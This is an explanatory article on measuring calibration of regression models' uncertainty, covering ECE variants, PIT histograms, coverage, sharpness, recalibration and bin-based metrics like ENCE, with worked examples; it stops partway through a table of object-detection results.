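# Expected calibration error for regression, and what coverage and sharpness add

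## What does a regression model state about its uncertainty, and what makes the statement good?

Regression is the task of predicting a number from known inputs, such as tomorrow's noon temperature from today's weather readings, or a house's price from its size and location. A plain regression model returns one number per case. Many models also give a range or a whole probability distribution, which helps people judge how far to trust the prediction. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common check on these uncertainty estimates, summarizes in one number the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. Machine-learning researchers first used it for classifiers, which choose among labels such as "cat" and "dog", and later adapted it to regression. ECE is often reported alongside coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's predicted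 ranges, and sharpness, which is roughly how narrow those ranges are.

### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature at a weather station as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. This is a predictive distribution, the probability distribution a model gives for one unknown outcome, given the inputs. The Gaussian is the most common choice, according to Valdenegro-Toro's *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), and a neural network can produce it with two outputs, the mean and the variance.

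The cumulative distribution function F(y) gives the probability that the outcome is at most y. For this forecast, F(20) is 0.50 and F(22) is about 0.84. Its inverse gives the quantile at level p, which is the temperature that the outcome is at or below with probability p. Here the 5% quantile is 16.7 °C and the 95% quantile is 23.3 °C.

The forecast places 90% of the probability between 16.7 and 23.3 °C, so this range is a prediction interval with a nominal level of 90%. It is called central because it leaves 5% of the probability on either side. For any Gaussian, the central 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, here 20 ± 1.645 × 2. The central 50% interval is much shorter, from 18.7 to 21.3 °C. The 100% interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it is useless even though it always contains the actual temperature.

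Some models predict a few quantiles, or only the two ends of an interval, instead of a bell curve. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) favour quantiles in *Beyond Pinball Loss* because quantiles need no assumption about the distribution's shape and are in the units of the outcome. Machine learning papers often call a prediction interval a "confidence interval" or "credible interval", and the three terms usually mean the same thing in this literature.

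### Calibration and sharpness

A single observed temperature is very weak evidence of how good such a forecast is. A reading of 24 °C tomorrow would fall outside the 90% interval, but one outcome in ten should. Judging the forecasts requires comparing many of them with their outcomes.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish calibration from sharpness in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is the statistical consistency between the predictive distributions and the observations, so judging it requires both. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions. It depends only on the forecasts, so we can know tonight that tomorrow's interval is 6.6 °C wide.

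In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) define calibration for regression as a condition on quantiles. As the number of cases grows, the share of outcomes at or below their predicted p-quantile should approach p, for every p between 0 and 1. If 5% of outcomes fall below the 5% quantile and 95% below the 95% quantile, then 90% fall between them, so the condition also ensures that intervals contain the right share of outcomes. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) count accurate predictions as part of calibration, which the definition of Gneiting and colleagues does not.

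A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything specific to the case being forecast. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each round draws a state μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster sees μ and issues the Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of the outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and had an average width of 3.29. The climatological forecaster's contained it 90.7% of the time, with an average width of 4.65. A weather forecaster who published the July average temperature and its usual spread on every day of July would be forecasting in the same way as the climatological forecaster.

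Calibration alone is not enough, so forecasters generally want the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated. A proper scoring rule combines both qualities into one number, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster issues the true distribution.

### The PIT value

The forecast's mean, and often its spread, changes from day to day, so raw errors are hard to pool. A 3 °C miss is much more surprising on a calm day than on an unsettled one. Statisticians handle this with the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT value of a case is F(y), the probability the forecast gave to a temperature at or below the observed temperature y. Five invented days with Gaussian forecasts show how it works.

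| Day | Mean and standard deviation (°C) | Central 90% interval (°C) | Observed (°C) | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 2 | 16.7 to 23.3 | 21.3 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14, 1 | 12.4 to 15.6 | 13.2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 25, 3 | 20.1 to 29.9 | 29.5 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 8, 2 | 4.7 to 11.3 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 17, 1.5 | 14.5 to 19.5 | 14.3 | 0.04 |

An outcome lies in the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95. On day 3 the temperature was 4.5 °C above the forecast mean, the largest miss of the five days, but its PIT value was 0.93, so it was inside the interval. Day 5 had a smaller miss but a narrower forecast, and the outcome was outside the interval, with a PIT value of 0.04.

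If the forecasts are right, PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the predictive distribution is the true one, the outcome falls at or below the p-quantile with probability p, and this happens exactly when the PIT value is at most p. So the PIT value is at most 0.1 with probability 0.1, at most 0.2 with probability 0.2, and so on, which is what a uniform distribution means. This holds for any continuous F, whatever its mean, spread or shape, so PIT values from very different days can go into one histogram. Over a thousand days, about a hundred PIT values should fall in each tenth of the range.

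Departures from a flat histogram have recognisable shapes. Let the temperature truly vary around the forecast mean with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

- If the model gives 1 °C instead, its 90% intervals contain only about 59% of outcomes, and PIT values pile up near 0 and 1 in a U.
- If it gives 4 °C, the intervals contain 99.9% of outcomes, and the histogram has a hump in the middle.
- If the spread is right but the mean is 2 °C too high, coverage drops to about 74%, and some 84% of PIT values fall below one half.

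Gneiting and colleagues describe U-shaped and hump-shaped histograms in the same way, and associate biased forecasts with a triangular histogram. They also warn that a flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for an ideal forecast, since the climatological forecaster's PIT histogram was essentially as flat as the ideal forecaster's.

### Average, group and individual calibration

A flat histogram over the whole test set shows average calibration, which means that nominal levels match observed frequencies when all the cases are pooled. Large errors in different groups can still cancel out. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, point out that a forecaster can be calibrated on average while the outcome is always below the predicted median for men and always above it for women. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free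 conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose 95% intervals for the effect of a blood-pressure drug could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This would happen if 5% of patients were under 25 and the intervals were right for everyone else.

Group calibration partly closes this gap by requiring the same agreement within each of several groups chosen beforehand, such as coastal and inland stations. Adversarial group calibration is stricter and requires it in every group above a certain size. Individual calibration is the strictest and requires that, for each input, the PIT value be uniform over the outcomes that could follow that input. If the forecaster adds no randomness of its own, this means that its predictive distribution is the true one. The climatological forecaster is calibrated on average but not individually.

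Groups can also be based on the forecasts, for example all days on which the model gave a standard deviation near 2 °C. Agreement within groups of either kind is called conditional calibration. Its full form for forecasts is auto-calibration, which requires that among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, rank it above every other notion they define from forecasts and outcomes alone, and call it "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in regression. The climatological forecaster still satisfies auto-calibration, because it issues the same distribution every day and the outcomes follow that distribution in the long run. Detecting its shortcomings therefore requires looking at the inputs.

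Individual calibration does take the inputs into account, but it is hard to test because each exact input usually occurs only once, and one temperature is not enough to judge a whole distribution. Suppose the temperature that follows a given set of weather readings is random, with the distribution the model forecasts. The model is then individually calibrated. Now suppose instead that the readings determine the temperature completely, but through a rule so irregular that temperatures scatter around the forecasts just as they do in the first case. The model is then wrong for every set of readings, because the same readings would bring the same temperature, and the same PIT value, every time. As long as no set of readings recurs, test data from the two cases look the same.

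Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, assuming that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. If a test on finite data sometimes passes a given non-random forecaster, there is another source of data on which the forecaster passes at least as often but is badly miscalibrated at practically every input. They measure the error at an input by the area between the cumulative curve of its PIT values and that of a uniform distribution, and on this other source the area is at least 1/4. The second world above meets this bound, since a PIT value fixed at 0.5 gives an area of exactly 1/4 and one fixed anywhere else gives more.

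The result can be loosened by assuming that similar readings lead to similar temperature distributions, so that neighbouring cases can stand in for repeats. Zhao and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to verify and help less as the number of inputs grows. They propose forecasters that randomize their predictions, for which there is a condition that can be checked. However, averaging several of the random forecasts for one input destroys the property.

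Finite data can show that a model's intervals are wrong for some inputs. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether the outcome will fall inside its interval. If the 90% intervals were right for every input, no classifier could do better in expectation than predicting 90% every time, so one that reliably does better on new cases reveals a violation. A classifier that finds no violation may be too weak or may lack the relevant input. *Bet on Features* (2026), a study of auditing quantile forecasts, shows that an audit has no power to detect errors that only unobserved features would reveal.

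### ECE for classifiers, and the trouble with real numbers

A classifier returns a label and a confidence, the probability that the label is right. Among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the departure from this with ECE, which they take from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. They sort the test predictions into equally wide bins by confidence, compare the share of correct labels in each bin (its accuracy) with the average confidence there, and average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

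ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and a second bin holds the other 40, with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

This recipe fails for temperature forecasts for two reasons. When the outcome can be any real number, a forecast of 20 °C is practically never exactly right, so the share of correct predictions is not useful. The model also does not give each forecast a single confidence to sort it by. Valdenegro-Toro replaces accuracy with coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. Each forecast supplies an interval at every nominal level, so the evaluator picks the levels and counts each test case at all of them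 instead of sorting it into one bin.

A regression ECE built this way therefore compares frequencies over the whole test set, whereas a classifier's ECE compares them among predictions of similar confidence. Resin and colleagues explain that when there are only two possible outcomes, a suitably randomized PIT value is uniform only if the forecast is also auto-calibrated. This does not hold for real-valued outcomes, where a model can have perfectly uniform PIT values even though its predicted spread is too small on some days and too large on others.

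## How is expected calibration error computed for regression?

The computation needs a test set that the model did not see in training, and it has three steps.

1. Choose a set of levels between 0 and 1, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
2. For each level p, count the share of outcomes that are at or below their predicted p-quantile.
3. Take the absolute gap between each share and its level, and average the gaps.

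As a formula,

ECE = (1/m) × Σ |p̂_j − p_j|

where m is the number of levels, p_j is the j-th level and p̂_j is the share of outcomes at or below the p_j-quantile. Chung and colleagues give this formula in *Beyond Pinball Loss* and draw the levels at random between 0 and 1. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, use evenly spaced levels instead.

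An outcome is at or below its p-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most p, so the evaluator can compute the calibration error from the PIT values alone. The five invented days in the previous section had PIT values of 0.04, 0.21, 0.40, 0.74 and 0.93.

| Level | PIT values at or below it | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
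| 0.7 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.1. Five days are too few to draw any conclusion, because a perfectly calibrated model would often score as badly by chance.

Software sometimes labels the levels "bins", but they do not divide up the test cases as the bins in a classifier's ECE do. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) and related measures, which group the test cases into bins by stated uncertainty, are a separate family.

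### A distance between two distributions

Let G(p) be the share of PIT values at or below p. For perfectly uniform PIT values, G(p) = p. As the evaluator adds more evenly spaced levels, the average gap approaches

∫ |G(p) − p| dp, taken from 0 to 1,

which is the area between the cumulative curve of the PIT values and that of the uniform distribution. Zhao and colleagues used the same area to measure the error at a single input, and ECE applies it to the whole test set at once.

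Dheur and Ben Taieb identify this area as the 1-Wasserstein distance. It equals the average distance the PIT values would have to move to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Squaring the gap inside the integral gives the Cramér–von Mises distance, which statisticians use to test whether a sample follows a given distribution. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) lists tests based on both distances as alternatives to inspecting a PIT histogram by eye.

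The integral has a maximum of 0.5, which it reaches if every outcome is below every predicted quantile, because G(p) is then 1 at all levels. If half the PIT values are at 0 and half at 1, as happens when a model without bias gives extremely narrow distributions, the integral is only 0.25. An ECE of 0.2 is therefore much worse than it would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

The count jumps whenever a PIT value crosses a level, so gradient-based training cannot use it directly. Dheur and Ben Taieb replace the jump with a smooth step. In *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026) add this smoothed error to the training loss of models that predict several quantities at once. They first reduce each forecast and outcome to a single number, such as the average of the quantities, so that a PIT value can be computed.

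### Central intervals instead of quantiles

A second version of ECE uses the coverage of prediction intervals instead of the share of outcomes below a quantile. *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Cui, Hu and Zhu, 2020) calls it the expectation of coverage probability error (ECPE), which is the mean absolute gap between nominal levels and coverage. The paper also reports the largest gap (MCPE). For forecasts of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., Monte Carlo dropout, a standard method, had an ECPE of 0.258 and an MCPE of 0.432. The paper's proposed method had an ECPE of 0.006 and an MCPE of 0.019.

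Suppose a Gaussian model has the right mean for every case but gives standard deviations half the true size. Its central 90% interval extends 1.645 stated standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is 0.82 true standard deviations. If the outcomes are Gaussian, the interval contains them 59% of the time. The same calculation at four common levels gives the following.

| Nominal level | Coverage | Gap |
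|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 48% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.31 |
| 95% | 67% | 0.28 |

The mean gap is about 0.29.

The quantile version gives a much lower number for the same model. The 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Of the outcomes, 20.5% are at or below the 5% quantile and 79.5% are at or below the 95% quantile, so each quantile has a gap of 0.155. The interval misses too many outcomes at both ends, so its gap is the sum of the two, 0.31.

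This holds at every level when the PIT values are symmetric around one half, as they are when both the forecasts and the errors are symmetric. The central interval at level c ends at the quantile with level (1 + c)/2, and symmetry makes the interval's gap twice the quantile's gap. As c goes from 0 to 1, the quantile level goes from 0.5 to 1, and the matching levels below 0.5 have gaps of the same size. Averaged over all levels, the quantile version is therefore exactly half the central version.

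For a Gaussian model whose stated standard deviation is k times the true one, the central version averaged over all levels is

|1/2 − (2/π) × arctan(k)|.

The 1/2 is the average nominal level, and the other term is the average coverage. With k = 0.5, this gives 0.205, while the quantile version gives 0.102. Two papers could therefore evaluate the same model and report values of "ECE" that differ by a factor of two.

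There is no fixed conversion between the two versions when the forecasts are biased. If the spread is right but the mean is one standard deviation too high, the quantile version is 0.260 and the central version is 0.135. Too many outcomes fall below the 90% interval (26% instead of 5%) and too few fall above it (0.4% instead of 5%), but coverage adds the two ends together, so the errors partly cancel. The choice of version can therefore reverse a ranking, since the biased model scores better than the model with halved standard deviations on the central version but worse on the quantile version.

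### The calibration plot

A calibration plot shows the individual gaps that ECE combines into one number. It plots the observed share against the nominal level, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) adds a 95% confidence band around the curve to allow for sampling noise.

The vertical axis can show either version of the count, and the same fault looks different in each plot. The table describes Gaussian models that each have a single fault.

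| Fault | Plot of quantiles | Plot of central intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (spread too small) | Above the diagonal on the left half, below it on the right half | Below the diagonal |
| Underconfidence (spread too large) | Below on the left half, above on the right half | Above the diagonal |
| Forecasts too high | Above the diagonal throughout | Below the diagonal |
| Forecasts too low | Below the diagonal throughout | Below the diagonal |

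*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a quantile plot and associates overconfidence with a curve that drops below the diagonal on the right-hand side. A quantile plot distinguishes bias from overconfidence, whereas both push the curve below the diagonal on a plot of central intervals. Someone who sees only the central-interval plot might therefore widen the intervals when the fault is in the mean.

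The plot also shows the direction of an error, which the absolute values in ECE remove. In the formula above, k = 2 and k = 0.5 both give 0.205, so doubling the standard deviations scores the same as halving them. Chung, Char and colleagues (2021) show this happening with trained networks in *Uncertainty Toolbox*, a paper on the software library of that name. They trained the same kind of network with several loss functions on synthetic data and tested each on 100 points. Two of the networks had nearly the same ECE, 0.057 and 0.056, but their calibration curves were on opposite sides of the diagonal. The first was underconfident, with an average stated standard deviation of 1.45 when the true average was 0.83. The second was overconfident, with an average of 0.73. The true distribution had an ECE of 0.013 on the same 100 points.

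*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) suggests a remedy: keep the sign of the area between the curve and the diagonal. This works for central intervals but can fail on a quantile plot. There, the model with halved standard deviations has equal areas above and below the diagonal, so its signed area is zero.

The same work criticises the field for confusing the size of the uncertainty with the shape of the distribution. Suppose a model gives Gaussian forecasts with the correct standard deviation, but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The 50% intervals then contain 61% of outcomes, the 80% intervals 84%, the 90% intervals 90% and the 95% intervals 94%. The mean gap is 0.04 even though the standard deviation is correct. This score would mislead someone who needs only a standard deviation, but someone who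 relies on the 50% intervals would want to know that they are too wide.

### Squared gaps and recalibration

Before the absolute version became common, Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of squared gaps:

cal = Σ w_j × (p_j − p̂_j)²

The paper sets every weight w_j to 1 in its experiments. As an alternative, it suggests weights proportional to the number of outcomes at or below each quantile, which reduces the influence of levels with little data. Each count covers a one-sided range, from minus infinity up to a quantile. The paper calls these ranges "confidence intervals", so the measure is easy to mistake for one based on central intervals.

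Kuleshov and colleagues used the measure to test a recalibration method, which adjusts a trained model's stated probabilities. The method first computes the PIT values on a set of cases with known outcomes. It then fits a function R that maps each nominal level to the share of PIT values at or below it. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below their 95% quantiles, R(0.95) is 0.80, and the method relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles. The recalibrated forecast R(F(y)) then replaces F(y). For the model with halved standard deviations, the corrected 95% quantile is the model's original 99.95% quantile.

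They recommend fitting R with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Dheur and Ben Taieb credit Utpala and Rai with showing that the cumulative curve of the PIT values gives the same result. The observed share never falls as the level rises, so isotonic regression leaves the curve unchanged. Dheur and Ben Taieb also prove that this kind of recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to guarantee average coverage at any sample size.

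The experiment used eight public datasets from the UCI repository, each with 194 to 8,192 examples. Kuleshov and colleagues set aside a random quarter of each dataset for testing and averaged the results over five such splits. They recalibrated two models, a Bayesian linear regression and a neural network that estimates its uncertainty by randomly switching off units (dropout).

| Dataset | Linear regression, before | After | Neural network, before | After |
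|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| auto | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| crime | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| kinematics | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| stocks | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| cpu | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| bank | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| wine | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.028 |

The neural network improved on all eight datasets, and its average score fell from 0.125 to 0.030. After recalibration, it also scored better than the competing methods, concrete dropout and deep ensembles, on every dataset. The linear regression improved on six datasets and got slightly worse on mpg and bank.

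These results are good evidence that the method improves average calibration, but weaker evidence that it improves forecasts overall. Recalibration moves the curve on the quantile plot towards the diagonal, and the score measures the curve's distance from that diagonal. The smallest dataset left fewer than 50 cases for testing, so a change as small as the one from 0.053 to 0.057 may mean little. Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on separate data, but in this experiment they fitted it on the training set and report no significant overfitting. They also note that recalibration can make forecasts less sharp when the original intervals were too narrow.

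### One model, many numbers

Cui and colleagues switched from squared to absolute gaps because gaps between probabilities are smaller than 1, so squaring shrinks them (0.1 becomes 0.01) and makes models hard to tell apart. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight relative to small ones. Others kept squaring the gaps, and the measures now have many names.

- Wibbeke and colleagues call the sum of squared gaps the calibration score. They also describe a version by Zelikman and colleagues that takes the root of the mean squared gap, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.
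- Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, call the unweighted sum the coverage calibration error. Their guide covers models that interpret the optical pulse signals recorded by devices such as smartwatches.
- Dheur and Ben Taieb call the mean absolute gap for quantiles the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), as do Laajil and colleagues.
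- *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) uses the miscalibration area, which it traces to Tran and colleagues. This is the area between the diagonal and the curve for central intervals. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) defines it in the same way.

The next table gives these measures for the model with halved standard deviations, assuming a test set so large that sampling noise disappears. The measures use levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, except for the miscalibration area, which uses all levels.

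| Measure | What it compares with the level | How it combines the gaps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE for quantiles, PCE | Share below the quantile | Mean of absolute gaps | 0.10 |
| ECPE | Coverage of central intervals | Mean of absolute gaps | 0.22 |
| MCPE | Coverage of central intervals | Largest gap | 0.32 |
| Miscalibration area | Coverage of central intervals | Area | 0.20 |
| Calibration score, coverage calibration error | Share below the quantile | Sum of squared gaps | 0.11 |
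| Root-mean-square version | Share below the quantile | Root of the mean squared gap | 0.11 |

The last two values agree only by coincidence. With 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, the sum of squares rises to about 1.3, while the root-mean-square version stays at 0.11. Because a sum grows with the number of levels, a calibration score is hard to interpret unless the paper also states how many levels it used.

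Averages depend less on the number of levels, but they still depend on which levels are chosen. This model's ECPE is 0.29 at the 50, 80, 90 and 95% levels and 0.22 at the nine evenly spaced levels. The first average is higher because it leaves out the low levels, where the model's gaps are small. The coverage of a 10% interval, for example, can fall at most 10 percentage points below its nominal level.

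The name "ECE" can refer to more than one version. The formula for ECE in the *Uncertainty Toolbox* paper counts outcomes below quantiles. The documentation for the library's *metrics_calibration module* describes the function for mean absolute calibration error as "identical to ECE", but by default the function counts outcomes in central intervals at 100 levels. It matches the paper's formula only when the option "quantile" is selected. Someone who cites the paper and runs the software with its default settings would report 0.20 for the model with halved standard deviations, while the paper's formula gives 0.10.

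## What does averaging over the test set hide, and does grouping by stated uncertainty reveal it?

A model's 90% intervals could contain every outcome on calm days and 80% of outcomes on unsettled days. If each kind of day makes up half the test set, overall coverage is 90% and the gap at that level is zero, even though the intervals for unsettled days miss twice as often as they should. Errors can cancel like this at every level at once, which makes the ECE zero.

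### A random forecast with perfect average calibration

In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022) construct an extreme case in which the stated uncertainty carries no information. Each outcome y comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecast is a Cauchy distribution centred on 0, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its width is set by a scale γ = |z|, where z is drawn from the same Gaussian as y but independently of it. An outcome close to 0 is therefore as likely after a wide forecast as after a narrow one.

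The proof that this forecaster is calibrated on average takes three steps.

1. For a Cauchy forecast with scale γ, the PIT value equals the cumulative probability of the standard Cauchy distribution (scale 1) at y/γ.
2. The ratio of two independent draws from this Gaussian follows the standard Cauchy distribution. Using the absolute value of z only flips the sign of some ratios, and the distribution is symmetric, so y/γ follows it too.
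3. Each PIT value is therefore the standard Cauchy's cumulative probability at a draw from that same distribution, which makes the PIT values uniform.

The central 90% interval extends 6.31γ on either side of 0. It contains 47% of outcomes when γ is 0.1 and practically all of them when γ is 1. Averaged over all values of γ, coverage is exactly 90%.

The argument does not depend on the Cauchy distribution, which is unusual in having no mean or variance. Levi and colleagues note that a version with Gaussian forecasts must exist, and the Box–Muller method for generating Gaussian random numbers provides one. Let the outcome be the cosine of a random angle, and let the forecast be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/R, where R² is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean 2. The outcome divided by the stated standard deviation is then exactly a standard Gaussian,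 so the PIT values are again uniform.

ECE correctly reflects the Cauchy forecaster's average calibration, but a low ECE is no evidence that the stated uncertainty separates safe predictions from risky ones. Recalibration makes this problem worse because the isotonic fit of Kuleshov and colleagues always matches the observed shares on the recalibration data, so any set of distributions can reach a low ECE. Levi and colleagues attribute this to the definition of calibration, which they say might be acceptable for a model that gives every case the same variance.

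They also demonstrated the effect with a trained network. They generated 50,000 cases with x between 0.1 and 1 and y drawn from a Gaussian with mean and standard deviation both equal to x. They trained a four-layer network to predict y and gave each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 separate cases, the calibration plot followed the diagonal almost perfectly, although the stated standard deviations were still unrelated to the true ones.

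In an appendix to the 2019 preprint, Levi and colleagues compared the random uncertainty with that of a network that learned its standard deviations from the data and got them nearly right. After recalibration, the two calibration plots were almost identical. The same thing happened with an object detector whose uncertainty outputs still had their random starting weights.

### ENCE: comparing stated and observed error size

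Levi and colleagues define calibration differently. Among all cases with a stated standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error should equal σ². For example, when the stated standard deviation is 2 °C, the errors should have a root mean square of 2 °C.

An exact value of σ may occur only once, so they sort the test cases by stated standard deviation and cut the list into N bins with equal numbers of cases. In each bin they compute two quantities:

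- the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average stated variance
- the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared distance between outcome and predicted mean.

The expected normalized calibration error is the average relative gap between them:

ENCE = (1/N) × Σ |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j

Larger stated uncertainties come with larger gaps, so ENCE divides each gap by RMV to express it as a share of the stated uncertainty. Papers often give ENCE as a percentage. A reliability diagram plots RMSE against RMV for each bin, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

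The synthetic experiment shows why grouping by stated uncertainty helps. If the network's means are right, its root mean square error (RMSE) is 0.61 regardless of the random standard deviations assigned to its predictions. When we multiply those standard deviations by the single factor that best fits the data, they range from 0.19 to 1.92, but the RMSE is still 0.61 in every bin. The reliability diagram is therefore a flat line, and with many bins and plenty of data the ENCE is about 0.52.

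ENCE groups similar predictions into bins, as a classifier's ECE does, but it still averages within each bin. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which uses 15 bins, therefore describes such estimates as "still not perfectly local". The number of bins also affects the score.

### UCE, QCE and ZVE

Three related measures keep the grouping by stated uncertainty but compare something else within the bins.

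The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares variances directly. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, use it for tasks such as estimating a person's age from a scan of the hand. They divide the range of stated variances into equally wide bins and weight each bin by its share of the cases:

UCE = Σ (n_b / n) × |MSE_b − MV_b|

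Here MSE_b is the mean squared error in bin b and MV_b is the mean stated variance in that bin. UCE is in squared units, so converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies it by 3.24 but leaves ENCE unchanged. Wibbeke and colleagues warn that UCE can be skewed towards bins with large uncertainty and is more susceptible to outliers.

The effect of scale can be large. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, report both measures for RetinaNet, a network that draws boxes around objects in images. Before recalibration, its ENCE was 0.491 on one image dataset and 0.530 on another, while its UCE was 40 on one and 553 on the other.

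Küppers and colleagues introduced the quantile calibration error (QCE). For a single outcome with a Gaussian forecast, QCE is the average absolute gap between the central interval's coverage in each bin and its nominal level, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. They then average QCE over nominal levels from 5% to 95%. QCE also works for forecasts with no defined variance, such as Cauchy distributions, for which ENCE and UCE are undefined. Levi and colleagues' Cauchy example therefore has no ENCE, but coverage within bins of γ would reveal its miscalibration.

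The Z-variance error (ZVE) comes from Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*. It divides each error by its own stated standard deviation before any averaging. If v_j is the variance of these standardized errors in bin j, then

ZVE = exp((1/N) × Σ |ln v_j|)

A perfect score is 1, and the logarithm penalizes a variance equally for being double or half the right size.

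Standardizing first keeps each error paired with its own uncertainty. Suppose half the cases in a wide bin have a stated standard deviation of 1 and errors of size 3, and the other half a stated standard deviation of 3 and errors of size 1. RMV and RMSE are both √5, so the bin adds nothing to the ENCE. The variance of the standardized errors is 4.56, which reveals the mismatch. Pernot also found the ZVE less sensitive to outliers. In a dataset of molecular energies, a few very large errors in a single bin inflated the ENCE when there were few bins, but did not notably affect the ZVE.

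The next table applies all four measures to three bins of equal size, assuming unbiased Gaussian errors and a single stated standard deviation within each bin.

| Bin | Stated size | Observed size | Relative gap (ENCE) | Gap in variance (UCE) | Coverage of 90% intervals (QCE) | Variance of standardized errors (ZVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 83% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1 |
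| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 7 | 97% | 0.56 |
| Score | | | 0.15 | 2.48 | 0.047 | 1.37 |

Overall coverage is 90%, so checking only the pooled 90% intervals would reveal no problem. The last bin accounts for 94% of the UCE, although its relative error is only slightly larger than the first bin's. A team could therefore reduce the UCE by focusing on the most uncertain cases and leaving the overconfident ones uncorrected.

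The formula for ENCE also varies between papers. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) omits the square roots and averages the relative gaps between variances. On the three bins, that version gives 0.29 instead of 0.15.

### Results on road scenes

Levi and colleagues tested ENCE on an object detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The detector predicts each box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. They added an output for the standard deviation of each of these four numbers and trained only that output, so the predictions themselves did not change. They recalibrated and tested on separate parts of KITTI, a collection of road scenes.

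They compared two recalibration methods. Their own multiplies every standard deviation by one constant, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the recalibration data. The other is the isotonic method of Kuleshov and colleagues.

| Predicted number | ENCE before | After scaling | After isotonic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
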